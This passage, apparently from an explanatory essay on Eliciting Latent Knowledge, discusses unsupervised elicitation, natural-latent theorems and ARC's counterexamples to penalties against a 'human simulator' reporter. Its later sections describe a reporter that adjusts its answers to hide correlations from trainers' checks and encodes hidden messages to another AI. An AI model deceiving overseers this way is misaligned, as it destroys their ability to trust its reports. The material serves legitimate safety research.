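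ICM matched training on correct labels for checking solutions to maths problems and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On a task where people do badly, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote, ICM reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained on Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

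These results are much better than CCS's, and in two of the tests the right answers differ from what many people would say. But neither test includes a strong rival to the truth. Informed people can answer TruthfulQA, so a feature for informed opinion would give the same labels. In the other test, there is no obvious reason for a language model to represent how five annotators would guess the author of a blog post. ICM also depends on the concept being prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance.

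Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, connect this kind of search to simplicity. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where P comes from the pretrained model. ICM's score is a close variant in which each label depends on all the others, not only on the earlier ones. With its sign reversed, coherence is the number of bits needed to record the answers using the model as a code, so the most coherent answers are the ones with the shortest description.

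A search for coherence therefore also depends on a comparison of lengths. The earlier Δ compared two reporters, while this comparison is between two sets of answers. Suppose 1,000 true answers take 400 bits and the 1,000 answers that people would give take 300. The search would then select the answers people would give. The model that determines these lengths learned mostly by predicting what people write.

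Qiu and colleagues give a reason to trust the pretrained model. They prove that, among penalties on description length, the one with the best lower bound on accuracy uses the prior closest to the source of the correct answers. In practice, the closest prior available is a pretrained model, though it may not be close for facts that nobody knows. The proof also assumes that trainers have some correct labels, and Qiu and colleagues only conjecture about when a search with none would do equally well.

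One of their examples shows that a combination can be more coherent than one made of individually more popular choices. Suppose that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% divide equally among four combinations without it. Mayonnaise is then less popular than mustard on burgers and less popular than ketchup on fries. But mayonnaise on both has a coherence of −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, so the search selects mayonnaise. The search could similarly select the outlook of a consistent minority.

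### Tests with strong rivals to the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several of these methods on data that did include strong rivals. In place of ICM, they used a related method that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using the model's own earlier labels. Previous work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's.

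One test added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. This opinion was the strongest distraction, since extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. A second test used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, every method except one kind of ensemble, which combines many probes, produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual accuracy.

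Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on rare events, which matter for the vault because the diamond is safe in nearly every episode. They measured how often each method ranked a random safe computer command above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no fully unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on labels for an easy, unrelated task reached 0.87 with the larger of two models, but only 0.67 with the smaller.

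The last test counts against Burns's plan to choose between features by their confidence. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no correct answer, and tested whether methods would be confident only about the maths. Every method was roughly as confident about the politics. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, but the result suggests that the confidence of today's methods is weak evidence of whether a model knows the answer.

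Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and combining unsupervised search with labels on easy tasks. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

### Choosing between the truth and what people believe

Searching without labels therefore doesn't remove the selection problem. Fitting human answers selects a reporter that is short and matches the labels. An unsupervised search selects a feature that is prominent and consistent, and a feature that represents what people believe can be both. Errors in the labels cannot push the search towards the human simulator, but this advantage disappears if the predictor learned from human writing in which the same errors are common.

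One reader of Burns's argument thought that the distinction between supervised and unsupervised methods mattered less than how simply the model represents truth. If truth is a single direction in the activations, answering honestly is much simpler than nearly any way of cheating, and a supervised reporter with a suitable regulariser should also learn to do it. The reader thought this was more likely than not to hold for some time past human level, but was less sure why a model would have a simple representation of facts that people do not understand.

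One advantage of Wentworth's approach over a search for truth in a language model is that a summary of the vault's video doesn't need to include a viewer's beliefs about the diamond, since they don't affect the frames. A good summary of text has to include the writers' beliefs because they affect nearly every sentence. The video summary would still contain both the real diamond and any image that later replaces it, so someone would have to say which one the question is about.

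The owner could do that by pointing to the diamond in the first few frames, before the AI has acted. This is a human label, but people can judge those frames reliably, and the label identifies an object without teaching the reporter how people answer questions. To follow that object through the rest of the episode, the reporter would need a summary separated into objects and a way to track the diamond once it is out of sight.

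## What the mathematics of natural latents guarantees

The arguments so far have mostly assumed that a faithful translation exists when a predictor shares our concepts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that one exists for natural latents, while assuming little about how the predictor works inside. Their theorems limit how much uncertainty the translation leaves but not how long the translator has to be, so they don't determine the sign of Δ.

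### Two agents with different hidden variables

The theorems concern two agents, Alice and Bob, each with a probabilistic model of the same world. For ELK, Alice can be a person and Bob the predictor. Both models include two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two stretches of video or two regions of a room. Each model also has its own latent, a hidden variable that explains how X₁ and X₂ are related. Alice's latent is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ.

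Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts. They then use three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability. They may disagree about anything else.
- **Mediation.** For someone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. If the observations are rolls of a die, the die's bias is a mediator, because earlier rolls don't help anyone who already knows the bias to predict later ones.
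- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone. In a picture of a bike, for example, any small patch of the frame reveals the bike's colour.

A latent is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Temperature is approximately natural for distant regions of a gas at equilibrium, because one can measure it in any region and chaos makes the regions' other details nearly independent.

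Whether a latent is natural depends on how one divides the observations. A die's bias is not redundant across single rolls, since one roll reveals little about it. But if X₁ is the first 500 rolls and X₂ is the next 500, each batch gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately natural.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

The central theorem is called "Mediator Determines Redund", where a redund is any latent that satisfies redundancy. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is a redund, then Λ determines Λ′.

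The exact case has a short proof. Because Λ′ is a redund, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal. If they could take more than one value, independence would sometimes give them different values. So Λ′ can take only one value for each value of Λ, which means that Λ determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell explain that X₁ and X₂ share information only through Λ, so anything that can be learned from either one alone must be in Λ.

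The theorem also holds approximately. Let H(A | B) be the average number of bits of uncertainty about A that remain for someone who knows B. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ leave at most ε₁ and ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ′, and that for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives at most ε_med bits of information about X₂. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

The bound follows from considering someone who knows Λ and then sees X₁. Their remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is at most ε₁. What they learned about Λ′ from X₁ is at most the information X₁ gives them about X₂, which is ε_med, plus the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given X₂, which is ε₂. Their uncertainty before seeing X₁ was therefore at most ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂. Wentworth and Lorell use one number, ε_red, for both redundancy errors, so their bound is ε_med + 2ε_red.

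Their example is a coin of unknown bias. Carol thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches have the same median unless the bias is close to one half.

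Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from biases within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of the range. For these biases, the median is close to a fair coin toss, which has one bit of uncertainty. With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. This bound counts the 0.058 twice, although the first batch determines its own median exactly. Using separate errors for the two batches lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

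The bias determines the median, but not vice versa, since 600 heads and 900 heads give the same median. The median also doesn't mediate between the batches.

### When translation is guaranteed

If Alice's latent Λᴬ is natural, it is a redund, so every mediator determines it. Bob's latent Λᴮ is a mediator, so Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ. Alice doesn't need to know anything else about Λᴮ.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. X₁ is itself a mediator, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. X₂ is a mediator by the same argument, so Bob could use either one as his latent. If Λᴬ has to be a function of Bob's latent in both cases, then X₁ and X₂ must each determine Λᴬ, which is redundancy. The guarantee therefore covers every mediator Bob might use if and only if Alice's latent is natural.

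If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so their values match one to one. If the latents are approximately natural, knowing one leaves only a little uncertainty about the other.

ARC had only an intuition that translating functions exist. For natural latents, there is now a proof.

The proof doesn't require Bob's own latent to be natural, but there are informal reasons to expect it often would be. A natural latent contains no more information than any other mediator, so Wentworth and Lorell expect it to appear in systems that have to pass information through a narrow channel. It also contains everything one can recover from each part alone, so systems that must cope with unreliable inputs should tend to track it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* claims only that the conditions establish an approximate match between a network's latents and a person's "in at least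 some cases".

### How often natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only when some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two parts are independent once that shared value is known. Few real observations meet both conditions. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates these conditions to older ideas in information theory. Wyner's common information measures how much information a latent must contain to mediate. Gács–Körner common information measures how much two people can be certain of agreeing on when each sees only one part. An exact natural latent requires the two quantities to be equal, which they aren't for most distributions.

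*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) uses the example of two people watching the same room through cameras in opposite corners. The natural latent should be whatever is in the room. But one percent noise destroys an exact natural latent, so the theory has to rely on approximate ones.

For example, suppose a diamond is in the room half the time, and each camera independently misreports whether it is there 1% of the time. These errors reduce Gács and Körner's measure from one bit to zero, because two viewers who could have agreed on one bit with certainty now face every combination of reports and can't be certain of agreeing on anything. But the diamond's presence still mediates exactly between the reports, and each camera leaves only 0.081 bits of uncertainty about it. By the approximate theorem, any exact mediator determines whether the diamond is there to within about 0.16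 bits.

The theorems assume that the observations determine the latent's value, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell tried to extend them to a looser definition, which allows the value to be partly random. They announced a proof that wherever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the problem is still open.

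### An exact translation that takes a million bits

The theorems are about uncertainty, which is different from description length. If H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) is zero, some function turns Bob's latent into Alice's, but that function could be extremely long to describe or slow to compute. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss description length or reporters, so the examples and lengths below are deductions from the definitions.

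Let X₁ be a random string u of n bits. Let g be an arbitrary function that assigns 0 or 1 to every such string, and let X₂ contain g(u) and unrelated noise. Suppose Alice's latent is g(u). It can be computed from X₁ or read off X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given g(u), so it is exactly natural. Suppose Bob's latent is u, which is also a mediator. Since u determines g(u), Bob's latent can be translated exactly into Alice's.

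However, the translator has to compute g. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and therefore 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions from those strings to a single bit. Fewer than one in 1,000 of these functions can have a description shorter than 2ⁿ − 10 bits, because there are too few descriptions that short. So a typical g takes about 2ⁿ bits to describe, as many as a list of all its values. For n = 20, that is 1,048,576 bits for a function that turns a 20-bit latent into a single bit.

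A short translator can also be slow, as in the earlier factoring example. If X₁ is the product of two very large primes and X₂ contains the last digit of the smaller prime, that digit is a natural latent, but working it out from X₁ could take centuries.

Describing the translator from scratch takes a million bits, but describing it given the predictor can take far fewer. Alice and Bob agree on the observables, so Bob's model must give zero probability to any combination of u with the wrong value of g(u). Someone who has the model can supply u, compute the probability of each value of the bit in X₂, and choose the value with nonzero probability. Because the model already contains g, these instructions might take 100 bits, and they hardly grow with n.

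dit's *Gács-Körner Common Information*, a page in the documentation of a software library for information theory, presents the same idea as a game. Each player knows the joint distribution but sees only one of the variables. Without communicating, the players must all write down the same symbol, and they try to make that symbol as informative as possible. In the example, a player who sees u can write g(u) without anyone having supplied g separately, because the joint distribution already specifies it.

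The shortcut works more generally. Alice has a rule, f₂, for reading her latent off X₂. A translator can take the value of Bob's latent, use Bob's model to forecast X₂, and apply f₂ to the forecast. Given the predictor, the translator's length is at most the length of f₂ plus short instructions. This limit doesn't grow with the predictor, so it would provide the fixed bound that the optimistic argument needs and ARC denies.

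But in the vault, X₂ is part of the footage, and f₂ is the rule by which a person recognises a diamond in it. The translator therefore does what the human simulator does: it forecasts the footage and judges it as a person would. Its answers are correct only because redundancy guarantees that the footage contains enough information to answer the question. So the assumptions give a short translation of this kind exactly where the direct translator and the human simulator agree.

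### Finding, relabelling and decoding a latent

When footage is misleading, the direct translator has to read the answer from inside the predictor. Suppose that the predictor has a natural latent for the concept, and that it matches ours one to one. The translator's length, leaving out the parts that every reporter needs, is then at most

bits to find the latent + bits to relabel its values + bits to decode it

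Finding one latent among about a million takes 20 bits. Relabelling means matching the predictor's values to ours. With k values, there are k! ways to match them, so choosing one takes log₂(k!) bits.

| Number of values | Bits to relabel | Bits to find and relabel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21 |
| 16 | about 44 | about 64 |
| 1,000 | about 8,500 | about 8,500 |

These figures are for the worst case, in which the matching has no pattern. If the values are positions along a line and both models keep them in order, a few bits are enough even for 1,000 values.

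The one-to-one match keeps the description of the relabelling short. If the predictor's latent is only a mediator, many of its values can correspond to one value of ours. Sorting a latent's 1,048,576 values into "diamond present" and "diamond absent" could then take one bit per value, as in the example with g.

The theorems place no limit on the length of the decoder, the program that works out the latent's value from the network's activations. They depend only on probabilities, which don't change if one renames the latent's values or scrambles how the network stores them. A network could store whether the diamond is present using 1,048,576 activation patterns, half for each answer, assigned without any regularity. The latent would still be natural, but specifying the decoder would take about a million bits. If the network instead stored the answer along a single direction in 4,096 activations,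 specifying that direction would take at most 65,536 bits, at 16 bits per weight. If one activation were high exactly when the diamond was present, the decoder would need little more than a threshold.

The human simulator may have the same three costs. Suppose that the predictor also has a two-valued latent for whether a viewer would believe that the diamond is present. Finding and relabelling it takes 21 bits, the same as for the truth. These costs cancel, leaving

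Δ = bits to decode the truth − bits to decode the belief

The theorems say nothing about either term. A proof that both concepts are natural would therefore leave open which reporter is shorter.

### Why a mapping alone is cheap

Without some limit on decoding, the existence of a mapping is very weak evidence that a network uses our concepts. In logical terms, we can treat people's answers as a set of sentences whose words might refer to the predictor's internal variables. An interpretation assigns each word a referent, and it succeeds if every sentence comes out true. In the intended interpretation, "diamond" refers to the predictor's variable for the diamond, but in another it might refer to a variable for an egg that happens to move in the same way.

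Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, provided that there are enough things for the words to refer to. A reporter could therefore predict what people would say and choose a dictionary that makes it true. Every answer would be a correct translation under that dictionary, even after a theft that nobody noticed.

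More labels would rule out many of the accidental dictionaries, since an egg and a diamond rarely move alike for long, but not a procedure that keeps constructing new dictionaries to fit people's answers. A length penalty might rule out that procedure, because a reporter that simulates people and then constructs a dictionary is longer than one that only simulates people. But training would then favor the plain human simulator, which is no better.

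Researchers might be able to exclude such dictionaries by testing whether a mapping predicts what happens when they intervene on the network. Causal abstraction is a standard way to do this. Researchers propose an algorithm that might describe the network and train a map that assigns parts of the activations to the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on one input, replace the part assigned to a variable with the value it has on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

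Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under certain assumptions this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complex, because any network then fits any algorithm that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, that some setting of each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. The proof constructs the map from complete information about the network and its inputs, and Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

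They then tested whether training could find such maps. In one task, a language model reads about two named people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to predict the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. They used Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training.

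With sufficiently complex maps, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly before they had any training. It also fitted the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect accuracy at every step. A high score in this test is therefore no evidence that a network computes the variable in question.

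The complexity of the map was more informative. One- and two-layer maps also reached perfect accuracy eventually as the largest model trained. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy followed the model's own ability much more closely. Training therefore made the variable easier to decode. This supports the hope that capable networks store useful concepts in a simple form, although this variable is far simpler than the location of a diamond.

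Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Trainers face the same problem when they set λ, the weight on length. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map if there is good reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade accuracy against complexity case by case.

Maps trained on one set of names did well on new sentences with the same names but failed on sentences with different names. Testing on unfamiliar cases can therefore expose a map that exploits the details of its training data. In ELK, trainers can run only part of this test, because they have no reliable labels for the unfamiliar cases they care about most.

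Natural latents restrict the mapping more than causal abstraction does. If both latents are natural over the same observations, they match one to one, so a two-valued latent allows only the correct mapping and its reverse. An egg that sometimes moves independently of the diamond would not qualify. Trainers who had already located the right latent could choose between the two mappings with one reliable label, which would avoid most of the problems caused by label errors. But tampering can make the wrong latent look almost exactly like the right one.

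### Tampering and redundancy

The following tests of the theorems' assumptions are also deductions. Suppose that two cameras watch the vault and that 1,000 episodes go as follows.

| Episodes | Is the diamond there at the end? | Do both cameras show it? |
|---|---|---|
| 499 | Yes | Yes |
| 500 | No | No |
| 1 | No, after tampering | Yes |

The latent for whether the footage shows the diamond is exactly natural, because each camera reveals it and it explains everything the cameras have in common. The latent for whether the diamond is there is only approximately natural, because each camera leaves about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about it and its mediation error is also about 0.01 bits.

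The theorem correctly implies that the two latents nearly determine each other. But they differ in the one episode that involves tampering, which is the episode the owner needs to know about. Conditional entropy is an average, so a rare case hardly affects it, even if the translation is always wrong in that case. If anything, the latent for the footage fits the theorem better, because it satisfies the conditions exactly.

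The errors in the earlier two-camera example were less harmful because they were independent. When one camera failed, the other usually didn't, so the diamond's actual presence still best explained what they had in common. Tampering makes both cameras wrong in the same way, so the false picture becomes the best explanation of what they have in common.

The averages also change once an AI starts searching for plans that look good. Suppose every episode now ends with perfect footage, but the diamond is missing in half of them. The footage then leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the diamond, so redundancy fails completely.

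The converse theorem implies that if the footage doesn't determine where the diamond is, some mediator doesn't determine it either. The footage itself is one such mediator. A predictor that represents only what the cameras will show could therefore satisfy both agreement on observables and mediation without having a variable for the diamond, as Wentworth warned in his account of the vault.

Choosing other observations might restore redundancy. X₁ might be what a jeweller would find on inspecting the stone, and X₂ the reading of a scale under the pedestal. Both reveal whether the diamond is there, even if the cameras don't. The theorem would then apply as long as the predictor modelled both and gave them the same probabilities as a person would. But a predictor trained only to forecast footage might not learn to model a jeweller who never appears in it. The thief could also tamper with the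 scale, so whoever chooses the observations has to anticipate the attack.

### When the predictor knows more than people do

The assumption that the two agents agree on observables is also doubtful. The predictor is useful to the owner because it forecasts some things better than people can. After tampering, it may assign a probability near one to the camera no longer being connected to the room, while a person assigns a probability near zero. One might hope that if two agents nearly agree, their natural latents will nearly match.

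*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a channel receives a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the channel works and its output X₂ is a copy of its input X₁, while the other is almost certain that it is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The agents' distributions are about 50 bits apart in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of distance between distributions. This is roughly how much evidence it would take to change either agent's mind.

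For the first agent, the million bits themselves are an approximately natural latent. For the second, the natural latent is empty, because the input and output have nothing in common to explain. The two latents differ by a million bits of information, though both satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. So a modest distance between two distributions doesn't ensure that their natural latents are similar.

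A camera is a channel of this kind, with the room as its input and the footage as its output. In the person's model, the objects in the room explain the footage, but the model of a predictor that has inferred that the thief is playing a recording has no such connection.

A different measure of distance might avoid the counterexample, but it would require new proofs. The existing proofs rely heavily on the way KL divergence adds up across independent variables, according to a reply in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's theorems.

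Another repair constructs the latents differently, by redrawing each observable at random given the others and using the result as the latent. In the channel example, the two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. An addition to the post extends the method to other pairs of distributions, although the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows. Agreement on what the latent's values imply is close to what honest reporting needs. The owner and the predictor can disagree about whether the diamond is gone, as long as they agree on what it would mean for it to be gone.

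Several readers doubted that the counterexample was a problem. One argued that a little evidence should often change someone's concepts drastically, as when a single clever experiment decides between two theories of the brain. Readers also doubted that agents trained on slightly different data would differ in this way. That doubt is reasonable for ordinary data, but in ELK the predictor and the person may differ in this way after tampering.

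Another suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of latents for each hypothesis, along with a probability that each hypothesis is true, instead of deriving one latent for the whole mixture. A predictor that worked like this would have one set of variables for a working camera and another for a camera under a thief's control. It would also need a variable representing which of the two it was dealing with, which is the one the owner most needs the reporter to find.

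## Which penalties against the human simulator shared concepts would repair

Trainers could penalise things other than a reporter's length. Christiano and colleagues considered four more regularisers, and entrants to ARC's 2022 contest proposed others. For each one, ARC described a world in which training would still find the human simulator. Many of these counterexamples assume that the direct translator is a long or slow program. If the predictor shares our concepts, that assumption may be false, and a regulariser that ARC rejected might work.

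Suppose the predictor has a variable for the diamond that is easy to find and decode, which is the most favorable case for shared concepts. This assumes more than the natural abstraction hypothesis claims, because the theorems on natural latents don't limit how hard the latents can be to decode.

The contest rules made a similar distinction. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had already listed. One of these was a world where simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, so a proposal that failed there could get only an honourable mention.

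### Counterexamples that need translation to be costly

Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising the time a reporter takes to answer, because the human simulator has to do inference in the whole human net even for one simple question. But translation can still take longer than simulation if the predictor is large enough.

The result also depends on how hard the training cases are. Some inferences are prohibitively difficult, such as working out the original text of an encrypted message, and enough of these would make the simulator slow. But they may never come up in training, and the translator might fail on an encrypted message too. ARC is more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample than the one against the complexity penalty, because a cleverly designed dataset might make the translator sufficiently faster than the simulator.

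If the predictor has a variable for the diamond, the translator is fast however large the predictor is. Reusing the predictor's model of people also helps the simulator less under a penalty on computation time than under a penalty on length. The reporter can point to that model with a short instruction, but it still has to run the model on the footage unless the predictor has already done so. The predictor might have done so if, for example, a thief's plan depends on what the owner will believe.

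Trainers could also reward reporters for varied answers, either answers that are hard to predict or answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes. If two episodes have identical footage but the diamond is missing in only one, the translator gives different answers while the simulator gives the same answer for both.

ARC's counterexample is a simulator that uses the internal state as a random seed. If a viewer would put the chance of a theft at 30%, the reporter answers "stolen" for an arbitrary 30% of internal states. Its answers vary with the internal state but don't depend on what happened to the diamond. ARC argues that if simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, then simulation with a random seed is too.

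If the translator is shorter than the simulator, adding a random seed only makes the simulator longer still. A large reward for variety could still favor the simulator, because truthful answers may not vary much. If the diamond disappears in 1% of episodes, the true answer carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, while a coin toss carries one bit. The reward would have to be small enough that the gain from random answers could not offset the penalty for the simulator's extra length.

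Some entrants proposed detecting the human model inside the simulator by training a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations. The reporter would be penalised if the second model succeeded. The second model would have to predict something other than the training labels, such as what people say when they are unsure.

The simulator could pass this test if its program were obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that it gives the same answers but is hard to adapt to another task. Many researchers think obfuscation can be so strong that one can do almost nothing with the program except run it. ARC again assumes that the simulator starts out so much simpler and faster than the translator that it would still be simpler and faster after scrambling. If the translator is short, that assumption no longer holds. But the test could then penalise the translator too, because people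 often act on what is true, so knowing where the diamond is helps to predict what they do. Trainers would need to test cases where people's beliefs differ from the facts, and these are hard to find.

Another proposal was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each. Trainers would penalise the change from one reporter to the next instead of each reporter's total length. The first predictor might be simple enough for training to find the direct translator, and small updates might then keep the later reporters honest. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers hope for something like this.

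It fails if a predictor starts to use a fundamentally different way of predicting. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor that tracks objects might begin to track individual cells as well. Even if the new method has only a little weight at first, the translator immediately needs a whole dictionary for it. If that dictionary is longer than a simulator, training may add a simulator for the new method and keep the translator for the old one. But if both methods represent the diamond in a simple way, the dictionary for the new method is short, and training is much less likely to add a simulator.

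### Belief that is settled before the fact

The predicted footage is the last thing the predictor computes. Christiano and colleagues find it suspicious if a reporter depends on this "downstream" variable, since the predictor has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can forecast what the camera will show. They suggest penalizing the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads, as well as for its own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the earliest variables and repeat the predictor's work without penalty.

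For example, a thief might put a fake screen in front of the camera, take the diamond and leave, and the screen might later rip. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips, because that determines what a viewer will believe.

The counterexample is a more competent thief who first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, and who will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, viewers are certain to think the diamond is safe, but the theft is not yet certain. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can determine either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is.

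Suppose the predictor runs in ten equal stages. At stage 4 it computes what viewers will believe, at stage 7 whether the theft happens, and at stage 10 the full footage. The translator is penalized for seven stages and a simulator that needs the full footage is penalized for ten, but a reporter that takes the shortcut of reading the viewers' beliefs directly is penalized for only four. A shorter translator would still need the result of stage 7.

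The shortcut can be useful even when every training label is correct. If the thief tampers with the camera but leaves without taking anything, "yes" is the right answer, and the shortcut gives it sooner. Shared concepts might make the shortcut easier to learn, since the predictor may also have a simple variable for what people will believe.

Christiano and colleagues still see some promise in this penalty. A reporter with the shortcut might translate honestly whenever the shortcut doesn't apply. In that case, training would have produced a reporter that contains a translator. If trainers knew all the shortcuts, they could remove them and keep the translator, but they generally won't know them, because the shortcuts depend on the details of the predictor and the data.

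Several contest entries penalised reporters for reading too many of the predictor's activations. If the reporter can choose what to read as it goes, a similar counterexample applies, because it may need fewer activations to work out what a viewer will believe than to work out what is true. Trainers could instead restrict the reporter to a small fixed set of activations for each question. ARC objects that a predictor might keep a list of claims in an internal language, with no fixed place for any given fact. This objection would not apply if the predictor kept its diamond variable in a fixed place, but natural abstraction is a claim about which concepts a predictor has and doesn't imply that it stores them in fixed places.

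Sam Marks, one of the prizewinners, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's state changes only slightly. For example, in a series of ten thefts, the fake screen might go up in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth theft it takes about 2 milliseconds and goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator reports the first nine thefts but then reports that the diamond is safe, while the translator gives much the same answer throughout.

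But a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences can reverse a fact by adding the word "not", so honest answers may also change abruptly. The world can be discontinuous too, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can greatly change where it is a few seconds later. Shared concepts would not prevent either problem.

### Looking consistent across episodes

A simulator generates each answer to be convincing about a single episode, so trainers could compare its answers across many episodes. If it reports tampering in one episode but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is harder to see, it is probably reporting what people can detect.

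Christiano and colleagues also give a subtler example. Normally, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. Some harmless-looking action X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in computer memory, raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor accounts for this, but people who can see that X happened don't know that it matters.

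When X happens, the predictor assigns about a 50% probability to the diamond looking safe. The simulator uses this forecast but infers the cause from the human model, in which tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, so it assigns about 25% to each.

| Given X | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if they were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | about 6% |
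| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and real safety almost never occur together, because either one is enough to explain the footage. Trainers could penalise this artificial negative correlation. The penalty would also apply to a simulator that uses the predictor's model of people, because that model would make the same inferences.

A simulator could look for correlations that would expose it and adjust its answers to hide them. It would need information about where the human model is wrong, but it might not have to run the whole predictor to get it. If the predictor were a trillion times the size of the human net, a model only twice the size of the human net could reveal many human errors and use very little compute by comparison.

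This counterexample also requires translation to be slower than cheating, which a diamond variable would make unlikely. Cheating also makes the reporter longer. On Christiano's earlier figures of 10,000 bits for the translator and 1,000 for the simulator, the cheating procedure could add up to 9,000 bits before the simulator was no longer shorter than the translator. If shared concepts shortened the translator to 2,000 bits, the procedure could add only 1,000.

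Christiano and colleagues say their argument that cheating is easy is "very far from watertight". If trainers choose the episodes at random, the reporter doesn't know which of its other answers they will check. But several sets of false answers might pass every check, so trainers would still need to favour simple or fast reporters. Shared concepts help because they make the honest reporter simple and fast.

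### Hidden messages to another AI

Random answers vary but aren't useful, so many prizewinners proposed giving the reporter's answers to a second AI and rewarding the reporter when those answers helped it with a task. The task was usually to guess the predictor's activations, but it could also be to forecast the footage or protect the sensors. A second AI with limited computing power will find it hard to recover anything from answers that use the activations as a random seed.

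In *ELK contest submission*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar put the reporter in the middle of the system, so that the predictor has to use the reporter's answers to forecast the video. They expected the human simulator to lose more of the system's knowledge than the direct translator, so forecasts made with the simulator would be worse.

But the reporter can help the second AI without being honest. It could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't judge. Suppose there are 100 such yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "no" 99% of the time. Honest answers carry about 8 bits in total, but the reporter can send 100 bits if it uses its answers as a code.

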